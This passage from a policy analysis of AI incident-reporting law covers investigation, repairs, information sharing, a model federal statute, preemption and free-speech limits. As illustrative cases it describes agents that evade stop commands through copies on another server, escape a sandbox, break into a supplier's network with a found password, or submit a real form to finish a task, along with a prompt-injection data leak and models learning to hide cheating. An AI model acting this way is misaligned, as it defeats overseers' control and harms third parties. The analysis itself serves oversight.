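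**Contextual factors** come from the particular task and its surroundings. The instructions may be vague, a tool may be unavailable, the agent may have more access than the task requires, or a web page may contain hidden instructions from an attacker.

**Cognitive errors** are failures in how an agent handles a task. The agent may overlook something, misunderstand its significance, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one badly. Ezell and colleagues use these labels to describe behaviour and don't assume that an agent thinks like a person.

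| Record | System | Context | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's instructions and outside information the agent received | | Yes | |
| Scaffolding logs, system documents and change logs | Yes | | |
| Tool versions, permissions and errors | | Yes | |
| The model's written reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model's responses and actions, with timestamps | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Claude's visa applications show why the distinctions matter. The practice form's failure to load and the agent's access to the real website were both contextual factors, but the cognitive error could have been one of several. The agent may not have noticed that the second form was real, or may not have understood that submitting it would have consequences. It may also have understood this and submitted the form anyway to finish the job, perhaps because its training had rewarded finishing jobs.

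A clearer label on the real form might prevent the first error but would not prevent the last. An investigator trying to tell them apart would start with the model's written reasoning, but would also need the training records to test the idea about rewards.

A model's written reasoning is useful, but Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. They also point out how little outsiders can work out without internal records. In EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak confidential data. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell from public information whether the assistant mistook the hidden text for the user's request or identified it as suspicious and followed it anyway.

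Rerunning an incident can help, but the same model may behave differently each time. Participants in a NIST workshop raised this problem, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. If a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 attempts, an investigator needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Ezell and colleagues therefore want investigators to have the exact version and settings, and in severe cases access to the model's internals, perhaps at the developer's offices.

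The three categories leave out much of what people at the company did. The biggest open question about the Hugging Face breach is why the warnings from May didn't reach the staff who handled the July alerts, and analysing the model won't answer it. Sidhu and colleagues propose preserving records of oversight, approvals and how staff escalate problems. Investigators of AI incidents should treat the organisation as a fourth category and interview the people involved.

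### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief of September 2026, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations for reporting regimes. Existing laws fully meet almost none of them.

| Recommendation | California and New York | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Only some cases of deception | Only serious cybersecurity breaches, under the Code |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | Mostly | Probably not for models never released |
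| Require independent investigations of serious cases | No | No |
| Make agents easier to trace to their operators | No | No |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | No | Partly; signatories keep incident documents for five years |
| Pilot safe harbours | Confidentiality only | Confidentiality only |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | No | Partly; signatories report their corrective measures |

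Moran's bill would fill the gaps on near misses and safe harbours, and the FRONTIER Act's extra assessments after an incident would be a step towards independent investigation. The voluntary federal practices of October 2026 cover data preservation and repairs in more detail than any of the laws.

The Frontier Model Forum disagrees with GovAI about near misses. It argues that voluntary sharing is generally a better way to learn from them, and that broad mandatory triggers could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. This concern is reasonable for minor events, but GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through outside research and disclosures by companies and government evaluators, even though reporting laws already existed. The compromise proposed earlier, with prompt reports of a few serious near misses and periodic counts of the rest, should keep most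 of the benefits of both.

GovAI would reserve independent investigations for "sufficiently serious" events, a phrase that a statute has to define. The statute could follow the model of the NTSB, which must investigate some accidents and can choose to investigate others. Investigators would have to examine any death to which a model materially contributed, any theft of a frontier model's weights and any break-in by an AI agent at another organisation. They could choose other cases, including near misses, without needing a vote, because a few members could use a vote to block an embarrassing inquiry.

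### From a finding to a repair

Suppose investigators examine the earlier hospital case, in which an agent ignored its operator's commands to stop. They find that the stop command ended the agent's main process but not two copies it had started on another server.

The investigators would recommend a repair, and the regulator would make it binding. Keeping these jobs separate preserves engineers' willingness to talk to investigators without leaving the recommendation optional. The regulator could follow four steps:

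1. **Plan.** Within 30 days, the developer explains how it will make the command stop every copy, names an executive responsible for the work and proposes a deadline. It can suggest a different repair if it gives reasons.
2. **Order.** The regulator accepts the plan or changes it. If the danger is continuing, it restricts the agent immediately.
3. **Check.** An outside auditor tests the repair before the developer restores the agent's full access.
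4. **Follow-up.** The auditor tests it again after six months and after any major update, since a new version of the scaffolding could bring the fault back.

The federal practices suggest a good test for the third step. Under these practices, according to National Law Review, developers should replay the incident and confirm that the stronger controls would have caught it. An auditor should also vary the replay, because a fix may block the exact route the agent took but leave a similar one open.

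Even a long test can't rule out rare failures. If the auditor runs the scenario 3,000 times without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. An agent that faced a similar situation 200,000 times a day could still fail up to 200 times daily. A dangerous agent therefore needs a second safeguard that doesn't depend on its behaviour, such as a network switch that cuts off every copy.

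Retraining the model can make the problem harder to see. Baker and colleagues (2025), cited by Ezell and colleagues, found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could teach it to hide the behaviour. The federal practices therefore warn against repairs that make future bad behaviour harder to detect. A corrective plan should state whether the developer has changed the model's training, and the auditor should check whether monitoring of the model still works.

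### Telling other developers

Other companies may have the same fault, so the receiving body should send them an anonymised bulletin. In the hospital case, the bulletin would explain that a stop command can miss copies on other servers and describe how to test for this. Each developer would then have 14 days to confirm that it had run the test and say whether it had found the fault, so that officials can tell whether anyone has used the warning.

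The bulletin should go out before the final report. The NTSB took about a year to determine the cause of the Washington collision, and in that time an AI developer might replace the model involved. But it issued urgent recommendations on helicopter routes about six weeks after the crash. An AI investigator should send a warning as soon as it knows how to test for a fault, even if it doesn't yet know the full cause.

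Some developers already share information privately. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum has piloted the exchange among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Recipients may use what they learn for nine safety purposes, including improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents.

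The Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how companies use the agreement. The Forum has since reported that the exchange led to concrete improvements in its first year, but it gave no figures. Although OpenAI and Anthropic both belonged to the pilot, it was OpenAI's public announcement that led Anthropic to search its test records in July 2026. By then OpenAI had little time to warn anyone privately, but its staff had seen in May the kind of early warning that a sharing scheme should pass on.

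### Whether to exclude companies that don't contribute

Under a reciprocity rule, only developers that contribute information receive it. The Forum describes information sharing as reciprocal, but its published account of the agreement doesn't include such a rule.

Reciprocity discourages free riding. Each developer would like to read about its competitors' failures without revealing its own, but if they all withhold their reports, no one can learn from them. If developers must contribute reports to receive them, each will share if it expects the information it receives to outweigh the drawbacks of sharing its own. Reciprocity is therefore most useful for voluntary reports of near misses, since the law can require reports of serious incidents.

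Excluding a company that doesn't share leaves it with a fault that others know how to fix, and the people harmed by that fault had no say in the company's decision. Suppose three developers outside the scheme have the same fault, and each has a 5 percent chance of a serious incident during the year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident is about 14 percent (1 − 0.95³). The excluded companies may also be small developers that have few safety staff and most need the warning.

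A better rule would be to send urgent warnings and instructions for fixing a fault to every developer that might have it, including companies that modify open models. Only developers that keep contributing would receive extras such as detailed case studies, shared test software and comparisons of their near-miss rates with the industry's. A developer with no incidents could qualify by filing its regular count, even if the count was zero.

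Security may still justify some exclusions. A bulletin that explains how to get a pathogen recipe out of a model would be dangerous if misused, so officials might send an untrustworthy developer only the fix. They should base that decision on the risk of misuse, not on whether the company has contributed.

### Public statistics

From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. These reports may contain very little, because the state defines such incidents so narrowly that there may be only one or two a year, and officials would struggle to describe a single incident usefully without identifying the company.

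The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Warner, would gather a wider range of cases. It would create a public database and have NIST collect voluntary reports of confirmed or suspected incidents from companies, public bodies, researchers and civil society groups. The bill counts an event as an incident if it materially increases danger, even if nobody gets hurt. It would also give all reports of the same incident one number to help prevent double counting. However, a voluntary database can't show how common incidents are, because nobody knows how many go unreported.

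The number of reports is also hard to interpret without a measure of how much people use the agents. If reports rose from 40 to 60 while agents' total working time rose from 100 million to 300 million hours, the rate would have halved, from 0.4 to 0.2 per million hours. Developers could give their hours to the receiving body in confidence, and it could publish the combined total.

Hoefer argues that a body of reports can show which control failures recur and which alarming events rarely lead to harm. An annual summary should therefore group incidents by cause as well as by damage. It should also state how many repairs developers promised, finished and left overdue. The overdue figure may be the most useful to legislators, since it would show how many known faults remain unfixed.

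## Joining the parts into one statute

The design choices above fit into a statute of eleven clauses. This version is written for Congress because only a federal law can keep a report out of every American court and settle what the states may add.

1. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations must report incidents involving any general-purpose model it trains or runs, and the regulator may add individual models below that threshold.
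2. The company must promptly report a death or serious injury to which a model materially contributed, the theft of model weights or an attempt that came close, a model's unauthorised action on someone else's system, and deception that defeats monitoring in real use, and must send periodic counts of lesser near misses.
3. A first notice is due 72 hours after staff reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, or 24 hours if the danger is continuing, and fuller reports follow.
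4. The company must monitor its agents in training, testing, internal use and public release, keep the logs, and search them when a competitor discloses a new kind of incident.
5. One federal office receives every report, reads first those about dangers that may be continuing, and can demand documents from any frontier developer.
6. Large developers pay for the office in proportion to their revenue, however many incidents they report.
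7. A company that reports candidly and on time keeps its report out of civil court and avoids the punitive part of a fine, but it must give each affected party a factual statement and can still face lawsuits.
8. Employees, contractors, auditors and good-faith outside researchers may tell the office about incidents without retaliation, whatever contracts they have signed.
9. The maximum fine for hiding a reportable incident is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or of annual AI spending, whichever is higher, and knowingly hiding one is a crime.
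10. Independent investigators with subpoena power examine the most serious cases, and the regulator turns their findings into binding repairs and warnings to other developers.
11. A state may require reports of further incidents but not a second report of the same one, this limit lapses whenever the federal duty is not in operation, and the regulator reviews the thresholds every two years.

The office is also the regulator here, while the investigators belong to a separate board that can't fine anyone. The penalty clause includes AI spending because 3 percent of revenue would be zero for a laboratory that hasn't sold anything yet. A laboratory that spends $2.5 billion a year on AI could be fined up to $75 million.

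No legislature has passed a statute this complete. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed and that the more modest ones that became law mirror what the industry already does. Congress may well pass only some of the eleven clauses, so a drafter needs to know which ones don't work without the others.

### What fails when one part is missing

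Reporting its incident would cost the invented developer with $50 billion in revenue $150 million, or $60 million with a safe harbour. If someone else exposed the incident, the developer would lose $300 million plus a fine, assumed here to be $150 million, a tenth of the maximum. The example also assumes a 30 percent chance of exposure across all routes to discovery.

| Version of the statute | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | What the company does if it considers only money |
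|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | $60 million | $135 million | Reports |
| Without funding | $60 million | $65 million | Could go either way |
| Without the safe harbour | $150 million | $135 million | Hides the incident |
| Without penalties | $60 million | $90 million | Reports what it knows, but has less reason to look |
| Without investigators | $60 million | $135 million | Reports, but nobody can check its account |

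The figure for an unfunded office assumes that nobody reads the tips from employees and auditors. Only victims, with a 10 percent chance, and outside researchers, with a 5 percent chance, could then expose the incident. Their combined chance is 1 − (0.9 × 0.95), or about 14.5 percent, so the deterrent falls by more than half even though the fine is the same. A company that files on time also gets the safe harbour's protection whether or not anyone reads the filing, so the office can grant protection without learning anything about the incident.

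The FRONTIER Act comes close to this version. As introduced in the House of Representatives, it charges large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them. The fee could pay for the whole office if Congress replaced "this subsection" with "this Act" in the fee clause and let the Under Secretary spend the money.

Without the safe harbour, the company in the example hides its incident. In theory, Congress could instead get the company to report by raising the fine to just over $200 million, but a heavier fine wouldn't make the report candid.

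Removing the penalties weakens the regime at an earlier stage, when the company decides whether to look for incidents at all. In the earlier example, searching the old test logs cost the company more than leaving them alone, even with a safe harbour, unless it could be fined for failing to search. The safe harbour is also worth less without penalties, because part of its value is that it reduces fines.

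If there are no investigators, a company will still report an incident, since the incident is about as likely to be exposed as before, but the report may be wrong. Suppose the company blames a customer's vague instruction, when the real cause is that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks by any means. That customer rewrites the instruction, but every other customer is still using a model with the fault. The regulator will also struggle to prove that the company was reckless or left out an important fact, so a company that doesn't deserve the safe harbour will probably keep it.

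If Congress had to postpone one of these parts, the investigation board would be the best one to postpone, because the office could hire outside experts for the first few cases as long as it could demand documents. Without money, the office couldn't hire anyone, and the other clauses all depend on it having staff.

### Three incidents, with and without the statute

A fair comparison sets the single statute against a good patchwork of separate laws. In that patchwork, CIRCIA's final rule would be in force, and Congress would have amended the law so that a company's own agent can count as an intruder. The SEC and the FTC would keep their present powers, and there would be no AI office.

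During a hacking test at a company called Cedar, a model escapes its sandbox and reaches the internet through a badly configured proxy, a server that relays web traffic. It downloads four public manuals but does no harm before an engineer cuts the connection 40 minutes later.

Under the model statute, Cedar doesn't have to report the escape promptly, because downloading public documents isn't an unauthorised action on someone else's system. It adds the escape to its next count of near misses and lists the proxy as the cause. If two other developers list the same cause that quarter, the office can warn the rest.

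Under the patchwork, Cedar doesn't have to report the escape to anyone, because it did no substantial damage to Cedar's systems and happened in a test that CISA might exempt. But the federal practices of October 2026 invite developers to share such events with the AI centres at NIST and the NSA. If Cedar does so, the government learns just as much, perhaps weeks earlier than it would from a quarterly count. If a company is willing to share, the patchwork therefore works as well as a single statute and costs less. But the government would still have no way to tell how many unwilling companies had the same problem.

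At 10 a.m. on a Saturday, security staff at a company called Hazel confirm that an intruder has used a contractor's password to copy the weights of the company's best model.

The model statute gives Hazel until 10 a.m. on Tuesday to send its first notice, or 10 a.m. on Sunday if the danger is continuing, which it arguably is, since the thief has a working copy. Under the patchwork, Hazel reports to CISA by 10 a.m. on Tuesday. CISA knows much more about tracing intruders than a new AI office would, and CIRCIA restricts regulators' use of the report more tightly than the model statute does.

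The patchwork does about as well here, and better on the intrusion itself. It lacks someone who can work out what the thief can do with the model. An AI specialist would ask whether the safeguards are in the weights or in separate software that the thief doesn't have, and whether the model can help make a pathogen. Congress could keep CISA as the lead agency, add those two questions to its form and have it send the AI office a copy of each completed form.

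In March, an AI purchasing agent used by staff at a company called Rowan finds an old password, uses it to enter a supplier's network and copies design files. A manager changes the password and tells the team to write nothing down. In September, a network engineer reports the incident to the government.

The model statute protects the engineer even though she doesn't work on safety. The office demands the logs, which Rowan had to keep, and the investigators must take the case because an agent broke into another organisation. Rowan has lost its safe harbour and faces the full fine. The supplier finally gets a factual statement and can sue.

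Under the patchwork, the result depends on which office the engineer calls. CISA can subpoena Rowan and pass what it learns to prosecutors, but CIRCIA sets no fine for staying silent and doesn't stop Rowan from firing her. The FTC can act if Rowan publicly promised to disclose incidents. If Rowan is publicly traded and misled its investors, the engineer would do better with the SEC than under the model statute, because she could get a reward as well as protection. If Rowan is privately held, she may have little protection beyond her state's general whistleblower law. In each case, no one has to find out why the agent used the password.

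### What the FRONTIER Act would take from the states

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting, and disclosure of how they handle catastrophic risks. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

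The June draft went further and would have displaced, for three years, every state law specifically about developing AI models, including California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors narrowed the clause after seven weeks of comments. A release on Capitol Releases describes that change and welcomes the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group.

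The narrower clause still covers far more companies than the federal duties do. The duties begin at 10^26 operations, but section 9 protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. If a small company's agent kept breaking into local businesses, federal law wouldn't require a report, and a state couldn't pass a law requiring AI developers of that size to make one. A drafter can fix this by limiting preemption to the companies and models that the federal duties cover.

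The word "new" is also unclear. California, New York and Illinois all signed their laws before the bill could pass, so a court might decide that the obligations in those laws aren't new and leave them in force. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names these three laws as the clause's targets, but the bill doesn't name them.

Timing is a more serious problem. The bill has no separate effective date, so preemption would begin the day the bill became law. The Under Secretary would then have 180 days to set up the channel through which developers must report. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, developers might have no federal channel until 28 August, and California might already have lost its power to require reports. Only the 24-hour notice to the police could apply from the start. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in June that preemption could take effect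 before a federal regime was working. CISA's long delay with CIRCIA suggests the gap could last well beyond August.

The July bill also dropped the June draft's three-year limit, so its preemption would never expire. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against even the temporary June clause. One was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose bill would have required large developers to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. It died in the Utah Senate after the White House opposed it, and section 9 would probably void a new version. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a Washington panel on 1 December, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

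The case for preemption is mostly about cost. Broadband Breakfast reports an estimate by CCIA, a technology trade group, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of the saving is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and it depends on CCIA's assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind. States enacted 131 of these in 2025 alone, but only three states have frontier reporting laws. A developer with four incidents a year would owe those three states a dozen reports at most, a nuisance that wouldn't threaten the industry.

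Under Trahan's November summary, more protective state laws would stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that somebody would then have to decide which laws are more protective. Suppose a state requires reports within 48 hours, but only of incidents that injure someone. Its deadline is stricter than the FRONTIER Act's, but its definition of an incident is narrower. If courts had to compare the laws as a whole, nobody could predict the result. Congress could tell them to compare one duty at a time, so that the state's 48-hour deadline would apply to incidents that injure someone and federal law would cover all others.

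The model statute avoids the comparison by forbidding only duplicate reports. For incidents that federal law covers, California would give up the 48-hour deadline that Newsom's panel proposed, but the federal deadline would be only a day later. California could still require reports of incidents that Congress left out.

The administration has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over them. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a statement that federal law implicitly displaces a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. An executive order doesn't override a state statute by itself, so a developer that stopped reporting to California because of the order or the FTC statement would take a large legal risk.

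### One report for several authorities

California's and New York's laws already allow each state to accept an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of its own, which is a gentler solution than preemption.

Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026) explains New York's version. The Department of Financial Services (DFS) has to adopt a regulation that accepts the federal standard, which can be a law or a guidance document. A developer that wants to use that standard must notify DFS, and DFS still gets copies of the reports. No suitable federal standard existed when the law firm wrote in May.

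SB 53's version differs in two ways. The federal rule doesn't have to require developers to send reports to California, so the state could end up with none. But a developer that chooses the federal rule and then breaks it also violates SB 53, so California can still impose its own penalty.

The FRONTIER Act's incident reporting would probably qualify in both states, since its deadline is at least as short as theirs and its definition of an incident is wider. New York might object to the apparent drafting mistake that could excuse developers from reporting the most urgent incidents to the Under Secretary. CIRCIA alone wouldn't qualify, because it covers cyber incidents but not, for example, a model deceiving its developer. Both states can also designate guidance, so they could in theory accept the October federal practices, but only if those set deadlines and duties as strict as their own.

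These arrangements will matter more if other states pass reporting laws. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues suggest that states may move faster than Congress. New laws could copy the New York clause, under which the state gets a report and the developer only has to send one extra email.

A federal statute can go further and have the receiving office forward each report. The developer would fill in one form, and the office would send the main part to CISA, the states concerned and any industry regulator. Each copy would carry the same incident number, and the safe harbour would cover all of them.

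Congress can avoid making a company's EU duties harder to meet, though it can't excuse the company from them. If Hazel has signed the Code of Practice, it has five days to tell the AI Office about its stolen weights, which means by 10 a.m. on Thursday. The American first notice is due by Tuesday at the latest, so Hazel can reuse most of it for the EU report. The only EU deadline shorter than 72 hours is the two-day one for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and a company reporting such a disruption will often owe the American 24-hour notice anyway.

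Companies will still report some events only to the European Commission, such as breaches of fundamental rights, which the model statute doesn't cover. An American plaintiff might demand the copy of a report that Hazel sent to the Commission, so the statute's bar on using reports as evidence should also cover equivalent reports to foreign authorities. If a company hid an incident from both governments, each could fine it 3 percent of its revenue, so the statute should let the regulator take into account a fine the company has already paid for hiding the same incident.

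### Free-speech limits on compelled disclosure

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. An incident report is compelled speech, so a developer could challenge the duty to file one.

The most favourable precedent for the government is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer to disclose in his advertisements that clients might owe costs. Under that decision, a government can require a company to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the rule is reasonable and not too burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply this lenient test to a California law that made pregnancy clinics post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. But it wrote that it did not question the legality of requiring factual, uncontroversial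 disclosures about commercial products.

Drafters worry more about two 2024 decisions from the federal appeals court that covers California. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that online businesses write reports on whether their services could expose children to harmful content. The state would have kept these reports confidential, but the court still treated them as compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it found that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they define and handle content such as hate speech and disinformation. Both laws required companies to give opinions on disputed subjects, and the court applied its strictest test.

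An incident report is much closer to a factual disclosure. It gives the date, the model, the system an agent entered and what the company did next. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment firm's free-speech challenge to a rule requiring it to report its holdings to the SEC. Carmakers and medical device companies have filed accident reports for decades.

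A duty that requires a prediction is the hardest to defend. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a developer must report deception only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that this forces it to take a position on how dangerous AI is. Under the model statute, the test is whether deception defeated the company's monitoring, which an engineer can determine from the logs. This makes the duty easier to enforce and to defend.

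A court is more likely to strike down duties to publish than duties to report. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, and these are opinions on a contested subject, addressed to the public. A court might uphold the requirement by treating the assessments as ordinary product information, since they concern the developer's own product and not other people's speech. That outcome is uncertain, so a drafter should put incident reporting in a separate section that still works if the publishing duties are struck down.

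Other parts of the Constitution also affect the drafting, though less. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) struck down a rule that made hotels hand their guest records to the police on demand, with no chance to object first. The statute therefore needs to give companies a quick way to contest the office's demands for logs before a neutral decision-maker, except in an emergency. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes it hard to challenge a state law like SB 53 for unfairly burdening companies in other states. In that case, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states.

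### If a court strikes down the federal duties

The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no clause that ends preemption if a court strikes down the federal duties. It also lacks a general severability clause, which would tell courts what to do with the rest of the law if part of it is invalid. Courts usually remove only the invalid part. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), for example, the Supreme Court struck out one provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and kept the remainder, even though that law had no severability clause. If a court struck down the FRONTIER Act's federal duties, the ban on state duties would therefore probably remain.

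States could challenge this under *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress can displace state law only by regulating private conduct, not by ordering states not to legislate. Without any federal duties, section 9 might look like such an order. Developers would reply that it gives them a federal right to operate free of state obligations. In *Murphy*, the Court accepted that kind of right in airline deregulation, so the states could easily lose.

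Reviving state law wouldn't always help. If a court decided that a duty to publish risk assessments violated free speech, California's version would probably fail for the same reason. State law is more useful when the problem is specific to the federal statute, such as how it sets up the office, or when Congress never funds the office.

Congress could cover these cases with one sentence allowing a state to enforce its own rules on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting whenever no federal duty on that subject is in force and in operation. Because the provision would treat the three subjects separately, a ruling against the federal audit duty would leave federal incident reporting, and its preemption of state reporting rules, in place. The statute should define "in operation" to mean that the office has certified that it can receive and read reports, which would also close the 180-day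 gap at the start.

### Reviewing the thresholds and the rest

Ziosi and co-authors write that legislators who regulate AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, but that waiting may leave society exposed. Scheduled reviews make it safer to act early.

Two years is a sensible interval for reviewing the threshold. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, as assumed earlier, it would fall by three quarters between reviews. The regulator should publish its reasons for any change. A serious incident involving a model below the threshold should trigger an early review.

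The definitions need the same attention. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, or even the ability to help with cyberattacks. It also points out that it is awkward for government to develop those methods with the companies it will measure. Every two years the office could publish how many reports each trigger produced and how many of those led to a repair or a warning. A trigger that produced 300 reports and no repairs probably needs narrower wording. If a trigger produced no reports, it may be too narrow or companies may be ignoring it, and the audits should help show which.

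The statute should also keep the reporting duty in force until Congress repeals it, because if the duty had an expiry date, a deadlocked Congress could end it by accident. Preemption should expire after perhaps four years unless Congress renews it, so that federal officials have to show by then that their system works.

### A checklist for judging a bill

A reader can test most bills on AI incident reporting with these questions:

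- Would the bill have required a report of the Hugging Face breach, and would it require one for stolen weights before anyone is hurt?
- Does the deadline start when staff know certain facts, or when the company decides that it knows them?
- Who reads a report on the day it arrives, and where does their salary come from?
- Does a company that reports promptly end up better off than one that hides the same incident, at a realistic chance of discovery?
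- Can an injured person still get the logs and sue?
- Can someone outside the company demand the evidence and contradict its account?
- If the federal duty failed tomorrow, which state law would apply?
- Can the regulator lower the threshold as well as raise it?
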